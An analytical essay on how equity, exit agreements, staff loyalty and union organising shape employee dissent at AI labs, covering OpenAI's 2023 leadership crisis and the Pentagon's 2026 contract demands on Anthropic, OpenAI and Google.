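Owning shares probably gives staff little financial reason to want their company to accept a lucrative contract, although many people assume it does. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a $200 million contract is about 0.013 per cent of the company's value. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose about $667 if the company's value fell by the full price of the contract.

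That may understate the loss, because investors value a growing company at many times its yearly revenue. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the listing valued the company at about 22 times its annual revenue. If investors valued Pentagon revenue of $100 million a year at the same multiple and expected it to continue, losing it would cost the employee about $7,400. A government blacklisting that cut the company's value by 10 per cent would cost the employee $500,000.

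| Event | Change in company's value | Loss on a $5 million stake |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a $200 million contract, at face value | 0.013% | $667 |
| Losing the same contract, valued like other revenue | 0.15% | $7,400 |
| An extra 1% chance of a blacklisting | 0.1% (expected) | $5,000 (expected) |
| A blacklisting | 10% | $500,000 |

Ordinary share price movements are much larger than the effect of one contract. Zinner reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and that they closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading. The rise added about $356,000 to a $5 million stake, more than 500 times the face-value loss in the table.

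Employees who own shares should care very little about the income from a single contract, and much more about anything that threatens the whole company. A government customer can punish a refusal, so shares can turn staff against refusing its contracts. But shares also give employees a financial reason to oppose a contract if they expect it to cause a consumer boycott or the loss of a leading research team, since either could reduce the company's value.

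The third row of the table matters most to someone deciding whether to speak up. One person's petition signature or leak will rarely affect whether a government retaliates. If it raised the chance of retaliation by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $5,000, whereas someone who resigned with $3 million unvested would lose all of it. For most people, unvested shares are a much stronger reason not to resign than vested shares are to keep quiet.

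The 10 per cent figure is an assumption, and events in 2026 do not support it. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, shortly before the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. By the end of May, they valued it at two and a half times as much. The valuation might have risen even faster without the dispute, and a court had blocked the designation by then. Still, staff who feared for their shares when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms would have been better off financially ignoring that fear.

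People don't always work out such sums, and even a small holding can change how they think. For *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israeli voters shares, or money to invest in shares, and encouraged them to trade for several weeks before the 2015 election. This made the participants about four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured a peace settlement. Their holdings were tiny compared with an AI researcher's, and they didn't work for the companies. But the result fits the table, because the new shareholders paid more attention to a risk that affected the whole market.

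Shares may also weaken interest in collective action. Steinhorn partly attributes the scarcity of technology unions to high pay and stock options, a practice she traces to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. Only 3.7 per cent of US workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 per cent in other work. High salaries alone could explain much of that gap, and DeepMind's union drive shows that people who receive shares sometimes organise.

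### Stock options and whistleblowing

Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal examined more directly whether a financial stake keeps employees quiet. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016) covers several hundred US companies accused of misstating their accounts. It compares the stock options each company gave employees below the top executives during the alleged misstatements with its grants in other years and with grants at similar companies.

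One paper found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options during the years when they were allegedly misreporting. Among the accused companies, those that gave more options were less likely to face allegations from a whistleblower. The paper concludes that options discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing, and that managers may grant them partly for that reason.

The study could not assign options at random, so other explanations are possible. A company whose false accounts inflate its share price may find options a cheap way to pay people. Staff at a company that grants options generously may also be more content, which could make them less inclined to report it regardless of the share price.

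Options are more sensitive to bad news than the ordinary shares that AI labs mostly award. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $80 and the share trades at $100, exercising the option earns $20. If the share falls to $80, that gain disappears, while someone who owns the share loses a fifth of its value.

Accounting fraud is an imperfect comparison for a risky contract. Exposing false profits usually lowers the share price, because investors learn that the company is worth less than they thought, while news of a military contract may leave the price unchanged or even raise it. Fraud is also illegal, so one employee with good evidence can bring in a regulator. Someone who opposes a lawful contract has to change managers' minds, and may need hundreds of colleagues to help.

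The findings probably apply best to an employee who has information that could damage the whole company, such as evidence that it misled the public about how a customer uses its models. They are much weaker evidence about whether shareholders will sign a petition.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Beyond the ordinary incentives of share ownership, OpenAI used departing employees' shares to pressure them into silence. Kelsey Piper revealed the practice on 17 May 2024 in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, risked losing all their vested equity.

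OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity, which employees had already earned as pay, if they did not agree to stay silent after leaving. It therefore paid nothing for their silence. By contrast, a company that offers extra severance in return for silence has to spend money, and an employee can turn it down and be no worse off.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more capable. He refused to sign the exit agreement. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), and Kokotajlo put it at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He said publicly that he had given up the right to the money, which helped reporters discover the agreement's terms, since people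 who had signed could not describe them.

Altman responded the day after Piper's article. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*. The documents included company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. The signature does not prove that Altman knew about this power, because executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. But the papers show that the power was part of the company's founding paperwork for staff equity, rather than just a line in an exit form.

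The documents also showed how OpenAI applied pressure. It gave some people only seven days to sign a long, complicated agreement, and told at least one who hesitated that refusing could affect their equity. It could also exclude former employees from tender offers. For people whose wealth was in shares with no public market, being excluded would be nearly as serious as losing the shares.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It released them from their non-disparagement clauses, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose his equity but could now keep it.

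OpenAI dropped the terms within a week, much faster than any lab has changed course over a military contract. It gave up little by doing so, since it said it had never used its power to take back vested equity. Keeping the terms would have made recruitment harder, because candidates now knew that OpenAI might threaten to take back their equity.

CNBC reported in June 2024 that in recent tender offers OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity each but had limited some former employees to $2 million. The company then said it would apply the same limits to both groups. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

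Former employees have since become much more outspoken. In April 2025, twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, asked a federal court for permission to file a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to free its business from nonprofit control. Several had left before OpenAI reversed its exit terms. Under the old terms, they might still have found a way to speak, but each would have risked a large amount of money by signing the brief.

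In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company had begun removing them because they conflicted with its mission, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

The non-disparagement clause that Liguori made public when she resigned differs from OpenAI's. Researchers at DeepMind in London agreed to it when they joined, and no one has reported that it put their shares at risk. New recruits cannot know what they may later want to criticise, and are unlikely to turn down a coveted job over such a clause. Some staff had apparently forgotten agreeing to it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes how staff reread their contracts after Liguori left and found similar terms.

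Liguori told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she distinguished the boundaries people perceive from "the real boundaries". Google is not known to have acted against her. Other employees could learn from this that the company was reluctant to enforce the clause, which they could not have discovered while everyone obeyed it.

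Dozens of them then joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The *Washington Post* reported the dispute on 3 November. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the *Post* had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. This establishes that the clause exists, but not how many people it binds.

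Google made its concessions in stages. An executive told staff that the company did not enforce the restriction against people who had left. A spokesperson said that contracts for new recruits no longer extended the restriction beyond employment. In a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, the spokesperson added that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Steinhorn reported that by 1 December Google was considering amending existing contracts too.

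Staff had good reason to keep asking for a change to the contracts themselves. Management can go back on a promise not to enforce a clause, and this promise covered only former employees. A clause can also deter people even if no court would uphold it, because few want to test it in court. One DeepMind employee quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) thought that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". British whistleblower law overrides such clauses, but only for the disclosures it protects.

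Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Liguori with helping to force the reversal. The sequence of events supports that, though press coverage and the approaching union ballot also gave Google reasons to avoid a fight. Like OpenAI, Google was hardly using the power it gave up. Liguori believes no other leading lab has such a restrictive clause, and if so, Google could match its competitors by removing it.

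In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had barred some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they left, while continuing to pay them. The pay makes it easier for researchers to afford to leave, but the delay makes their departure less damaging to the company, because much of what they know will be out of date by the time a rival can use it.

### Anthropic's listing and the money to leave

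Once employees can turn their shares into cash, they can live without their salary and no longer depend on the company's share price. Research on other companies suggests that many do leave, but mostly for reasons other than protest. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew, and found that those that went public lost more of their skilled inventors. In *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie used US census records and found that going public led more employees to leave for start-ups but not for established companies. They suggest that new wealth made employees more willing to take risks.

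Sudden wealth alone leads few people to stop working. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, a 2017 study by David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues, found that Swedish lottery winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize. At that rate, someone who won $5 million would earn roughly $50,000 less a year, though few of the prizes were anywhere near that large.

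Anthropic's listing will be a much larger test. The company's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. If the total includes the seven co-founders' shares, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million. Early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits, so the typical holding is likely lower than either average.

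Most of this wealth is not yet available. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company planned to let existing shareholders sell some stock immediately and was considering longer lock-ups than usual for the rest. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion from the sale, so even if every seller was an employee, staff sold less than 1 per cent of what they reportedly hold. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

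A lock-up delays the sale of shares but, unlike vesting, does not normally make people who leave forfeit any. An Anthropic employee could resign in December 2026, keep all their vested shares and sell them in the spring. But until then, staff have most of their wealth in one company's shares, which they can't sell even though they can watch the price every day. Their financial interest in avoiding anything that might harm Anthropic may be strongest during these months.

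Charitable plans complicate this interest. The co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares with its own Class N stock. This stock has no general vote but, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), usually becomes voting stock when an unrelated buyer acquires it.

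Suppose an employee plans to give away 80 per cent of a $5 million stake. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the employee $100,000 and the charities $400,000, or $800,000 if Anthropic would have matched the whole gift. Someone who gives in order to save lives may care more about the charities' loss than their own. The same fall would reduce the value of the founders' pledges by $11.2 billion. Generous people can therefore have an unselfish reason to avoid confronting a powerful customer, and may find it more persuasive than a selfish one.

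Donors may also give less than they pledge. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Giving the shares away early would remove the donor's personal interest more completely than pledging them. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, transferred their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it themselves.

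No evidence had emerged by early December that the listing had changed how many people left Anthropic or how openly they disagreed with its leaders, but only two weeks had passed and most staff still could not sell their shares. Some researchers had resigned over Anthropic's handling of AI risks before the listing, so a protest resignation in 2027 would not by itself show that money had made the difference. A rise in departures soon after the lock-up ended would be stronger evidence, especially if the people leaving had large vested holdings and gave a company decision as their reason.

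A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff were warming to the idea of organising, partly because they worried about corporate governance that would concentrate power. This account is second-hand and comes from someone who works for a competitor and wants the union movement to spread.

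## Staff loyalty in leadership conflicts

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and almost every employee threatened to resign unless he returned. He was reinstated within five days. The dispute did not concern a contract, but staff who determine who leads a lab also influence its future contracts, because the chief executive largely decides which customers it serves and on what terms.

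### Why the board dismissed Altman

A nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI in autumn 2023. Altman sat on it with the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat.

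Much of the evidence about what followed comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its founding purpose. A jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right about Altman.

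Sutskever gave sworn evidence for the case on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, which gave him the opportunity. He took his concerns to the outside directors, who asked for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak.

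Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people named in them. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the board inexperienced and the process rushed.

Toner testified that no single act had led to Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern involving his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She had earlier complained that Altman hid his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. None of the directors' known complaints concerned a military customer.

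### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman the next day, minutes before the public announcement. In the announcement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he and three senior researchers resigned from the company within hours. Sutskever, who had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", defended the decision at a staff meeting.

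By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. They agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline pass. Executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would betray its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The directors also held brief talks with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever opposed the idea, and it failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

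Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal the company had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff. He estimated that hiring Altman's team could cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News.

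Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. Murati and other executives pressed for a new board. That night the directors stood by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Dozens of employees announced their resignations.

Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Around 2:30 am, Altman asked how the talks were going, and Murati replied, "Directionally very bad." When Altman asked whether to send the board the staff's letter, she said it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

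On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. According to early reports, about 500 people had signed, and the total reached 745 of roughly 770 staff, or 97 per cent. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", as Fortune (2023) reported that day.

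The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and every director who had dismissed him left except D'Angelo. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. According to GeekWire, Altman had exchanged messages with executives at Microsoft, the company's largest investor, about possible directors for the board that was supposed to supervise him.

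Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigators had found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The company published no full report.

### Why nearly everyone signed

Murati and Sutskever were among the 745 signatories even though they had supplied the evidence against Altman, so signing did not necessarily show confidence in him. Murati stood by her criticisms when she testified. She said Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Other signatories may have had similar doubts, though most knew far less about the complaints.

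In much of the letter, staff criticized the board's conduct, including how it had dismissed Altman and its replacement of Murati within two days. The directors' silence probably made this anger worse, since employees had to choose between a leader they knew and accusations that nobody would explain. Toner testified that Murati could have changed this by telling her team that her own concerns had influenced the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize ...". But Toner was defending her own vote, and the board could have explained itself without Murati's help.

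Fear that OpenAI would collapse is the best-documented motive, at least for one signatory. Sutskever testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Musk's lawyers tried to treat him as a hostile witness because of his financial stake in OpenAI. That stake and his belief that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees are reasons for caution about his account. But his explanation fits his behaviour, since he had wanted Altman gone for a year and changed sides once the staff began to leave.

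Employees also had a financial reason to want the company to survive. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk, but it went ahead after he returned. A collapse could have wiped out the value of employees' shares, whereas losing a single contract would barely change it.

Sutskever denied that he had worried about his own shares. For others, Microsoft's offer reduced the risk of signing, because its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised them jobs at matching pay. A promise made during a crisis was still much less certain than the nearly ready share sale. That December, Business Insider reported that staff had been reluctant to move to Microsoft, which suggests that part of the threat to move there was a bluff.

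Pressure from colleagues probably added signatures, especially towards the end. The first employees to sign took a risk, but once 500 of 770 had signed, not signing may have been riskier. Employees had spent the weekend posting hearts for Altman and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so colleagues could see who stayed silent. Business Insider reported that longtime employees had phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. Toner later said many staff feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

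These motives overlap, and a list of names can't separate them. The table shows what evidence could.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Trust in Altman | Staff rated him highly in anonymous surveys before the dismissal, and those who did signed first |
| Anger at the board | Signatories would have accepted a dismissal that followed a proper inquiry with stated reasons |
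| Money | People with the most shares to sell signed earliest, and recent recruits with none held back |
| Fear of collapse | Signatures rose sharply as senior people left, and staff would have accepted another leader who could hold the company together |
| Pressure from colleagues | Signatures came in clusters by team, soon after the manager's, and a secret ballot would have produced fewer |

OpenAI probably has some of this information, such as when each person signed and how many shares they held, but nobody has published an analysis of it. On the present evidence, fear that the company would collapse and anger at the board best explain why people who distrusted Altman signed the letter. Trust in him may explain why it started so quickly. Money is the hardest motive to isolate, because anyone who feared for the company also had reason to fear for their shares.

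Later departures also suggest that the letter was not proof of lasting loyalty. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati in September, and several safety researchers who had worked under Altman resigned the same year.

### Why the threat worked

Murati's text suggests that losing the staff did not by itself frighten the board. The directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to the share price, and at least one of them thought the mission might justify destroying the company. Microsoft's offer weakened that argument because the researchers could move there together and continue the same work at a company the nonprofit did not control. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us", according to California Insider. The directors now had to choose between Altman at OpenAI and Altman at Microsoft, rather than between OpenAI with Altman and no OpenAI.

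Staff who oppose a military contract rarely have another employer ready to hire them all, as OpenAI's staff had in Microsoft. Microsoft was willing to plan for a $25 billion cost to hire them because it depended on OpenAI's technology and wanted to keep the researchers from joining its rivals. No company has a comparable reason to hire hundreds of people so that they can avoid working for the Pentagon. Google employees who objected also had few other labs to move to, since most labs had accepted similar terms.

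The OpenAI staff made a simple demand, that the old leaders return and the directors leave, and everyone would know within days whether they had succeeded. Campaigners against contracts often ask for several things, such as an ethics board, limits on use and a right to refuse work, and a company can grant the easiest or promise to study them all. The board could also reverse Altman's dismissal without breaking an agreement with a customer or provoking a government to retaliate.

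Delay also favored the staff. They threatened to leave "imminently", the share sale was pending, and every day brought more resignations and more calls from competitors. By contrast, a company that faces a petition over a signed contract can usually wait until the press loses interest.

Executives made the threat much easier to organise. Murati and other senior managers supported the staff and were in direct contact with Altman and Microsoft. OpenAI's directors could hardly use bonuses to split the group, as Alex Turner feared Google would, because the managers who would have made those offers wanted Altman back. In most contract disputes, executives defend the contract and control both bonuses and internal announcements.

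Even with all these advantages, the staff had to compromise. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman spent almost four months without a seat.

The effect on contracts is harder to trace. In January 2024, less than two months after Altman's return, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. No one has shown that the former directors would have prevented this, and they might not have considered it a matter for the board. But the staff had helped remove three of the four directors willing to overrule Altman, and any later director who considers dismissing him knows this.

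### DeepMind's promises from Google

Before selling their lab to Google, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. Demis Hassabis, who started the London lab with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, gives the price as $600 million and reports that DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity.

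Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board as part of its deal to buy DeepMind. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies about the board over the following years. DeepMind confirmed that it existed, but refused to say who its members were, what they discussed or whether they had ever officially met. Staff who wanted to appeal to the board would not have known whom to contact.

For years DeepMind's leaders also sought more independence. According to Singh (2021), who summarised reporting by The Wall Street Journal in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, they proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so the proposals made little financial sense for Google. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google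 executives was to review DeepMind's work. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* described long-running tensions between the two companies.

The founders had much more leverage before the sale, when they could refuse to sell and Facebook had also shown interest in the lab. Afterwards Google owned DeepMind's research and paid for its computers, and anyone who left would have had to start again without either. Hassabis never had a wealthy partner publicly offering to hire the whole staff, as Altman did in 2023. DeepMind's researchers also did not publicly threaten to leave for the sake of independence. The negotiations were private, so many of them may not have known there was anything to support.

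*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* calls the contrast between the 2014 condition and Google's 2026 Pentagon deal "a cautionary tale". That fairly describes the outcome, but the terms of the sale have never been public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a binding promise, renegotiated it or waited until it expired. Hassabis was still running DeepMind when Google signed the deal and did not resign over it, so researchers loyal to him had no founder to follow out of the company.

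Turner's campaign began with Google's cloud sales to US homeland security agencies, whose officers had killed at least two people that January. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes the campaign's aim as ethics commitments that would "hold under pressure". A founder's private agreement had not given staff such commitments, because they could not read or enforce it.

### Loyalty to Dario Amodei

Anthropic exists because a group of employees followed a leader out of OpenAI. In 2018 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's head of safety, proposed that it require companies and governments to respect democratic and human rights norms before giving them access to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Other leaders objected that OpenAI had no expertise in judging this, and the proposal failed. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon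 Valley*, a profile published by The Information in August 2026, recounts how Amodei and his sister Daniela left in late 2020 with five close colleagues. Distrust of Altman helped unite them. At their own company, they could decide which customers to accept.

The profile reports that Amodei's leadership "engenders intense loyalty among employees". He speaks to the whole company twice a month about AI, politics and war, in meetings that staff call "Dario's Vision Quests". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, writes that he avoids "corpo speak" in these meetings. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo judges Anthropic's staff perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any AI developer's, and reports that some researchers called them "cultish".

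Recruitment probably strengthens this devotion. Every candidate has a culture interview that includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But candidates can guess the expected answer, and Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

The evidence for unusual loyalty is mostly impressions from journalists, investors and former employees. Retention figures offer only weak support. Jackson (2025) reported in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure came from the investment firm SignalFire, which put Google DeepMind at 78 per cent and OpenAI at 67 per cent. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is little evidence of loyalty to Amodei,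 particularly when Anthropic's fast-rising shares gave staff another reason to stay.

Loyal employees may still argue with their leaders. One person close to Amodei told The Information that employees can dispute a point with him on the company's Slack and that he answers "in good faith as a peer". Some employees joke that he has "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Altman's username. In Hirschman's terms, they have plenty of voice, but outsiders can't see how often it changes a decision.

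### Does loyalty help a leader refuse?

A chief executive who turns down a powerful customer needs staff to stay while the company suffers the consequences. Staff who trust the leader's reasons are less likely to leave when the share price is in danger or a rival offers them a job. Directors and investors also know that researchers could leave if they replace a popular leader. Some Anthropic investors complained that Amodei ignored their advice on the Pentagon dispute, yet they had little influence over him. This was largely because they had limited voting power, but the example of OpenAI would have discouraged them even if they had held more.

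The same loyalty protects a leader who wants to sign a risky contract. Altman's staff supported him without asking for any limit on future contracts, and after he came back the board was less likely to restrain him. A trusted leader can also persuade employees to accept a contract they would have fought under someone else. Employees who believe their chief executive understands the risks better than they do may take the decision to sign as evidence that the contract is safe.

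Loyalty therefore strengthens whatever the leader has decided, and its effect on risky contracts depends on what staff are loyal to. Staff loyal to a particular red line will support a chief executive who defends it and oppose one who drops it. Staff loyal to the chief executive will also support a defense of the red line, but they won't oppose a decision to drop it. While Amodei refuses the Pentagon's terms, both groups behave the same way, so Anthropic's unity in 2026 is not evidence of which group is larger.

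Some of Amodei's other decisions are a better test of staff loyalty. Early in 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company has also taken money from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although Amodei has written that AI should help democracies weaken autocracies. He told staff that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

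Some researchers have resigned over Anthropic's handling of AI risks, but nothing like OpenAI's letter followed either decision. Staff may have found the reasons convincing, or thought the issues less serious than autonomous weapons. The lack of such a letter would also make sense if many of them trust Amodei more than they trust any particular rule. Kaplan's argument about competitors would apply equally to a military contract that every other lab had already signed.

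Anthropic's staff vote on one designated board seat, which gives this loyalty some formal influence. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust tried to stop a dangerous contract, loyal employees could use that vote to protect the people who had signed it.

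## The Pentagon's 2026 demand and the answers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that four AI labs let it use their models for any lawful purpose, without further limits set by the companies. xAI agreed first. Anthropic refused on 26 February. OpenAI signed the next day, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and Google signed two months later. This dispute is closer than any earlier one to a natural experiment on why some labs refuse a risky contract and others accept it.

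The comparison between the three companies is imperfect. Google could see what happened to Anthropic before giving its own answer, the companies had different relationships with the Trump administration, and much of the contract wording remains secret.

### From similar contracts to an ultimatum

In July 2025, each of the four labs signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. It shows that all four companies agreed to brief officials on their newest models, run simulated exercises with them, and help refine models for areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told the outlet that these terms cast doubt on the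 red lines some labs later defended. But "autonomous systems" is a broad term that could cover a drone that navigates by itself and never fires.

In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon gave AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" terms. According to longform.social, the memo also directed the department to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by mid-February OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for unclassified work without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. Only xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" in full (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks, and a senior official conceded that the other companies' models were "just behind"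 for specialised government work.

An Anthropic employee's question worsened the dispute with the Pentagon. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that a Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern. If the Pentagon's version is right, one employee affected the negotiations without organising anything, because officials took the question as a sign that their supplier might object during an operation.

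The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to agree. He threatened to remove Claude from military systems and designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to remove the safeguards.

### Anthropic's refusal

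The company answered a day early. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, and argued that it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted the company's offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

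The talks failed over wording. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's last draft paired its concessions with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei wrote in a memo to staff that near the end the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which he thought exactly matched the use Anthropic feared most. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* summarises the memo, which soon leaked. The Pentagon has not published its drafts, so this account comes only from Anthropic.

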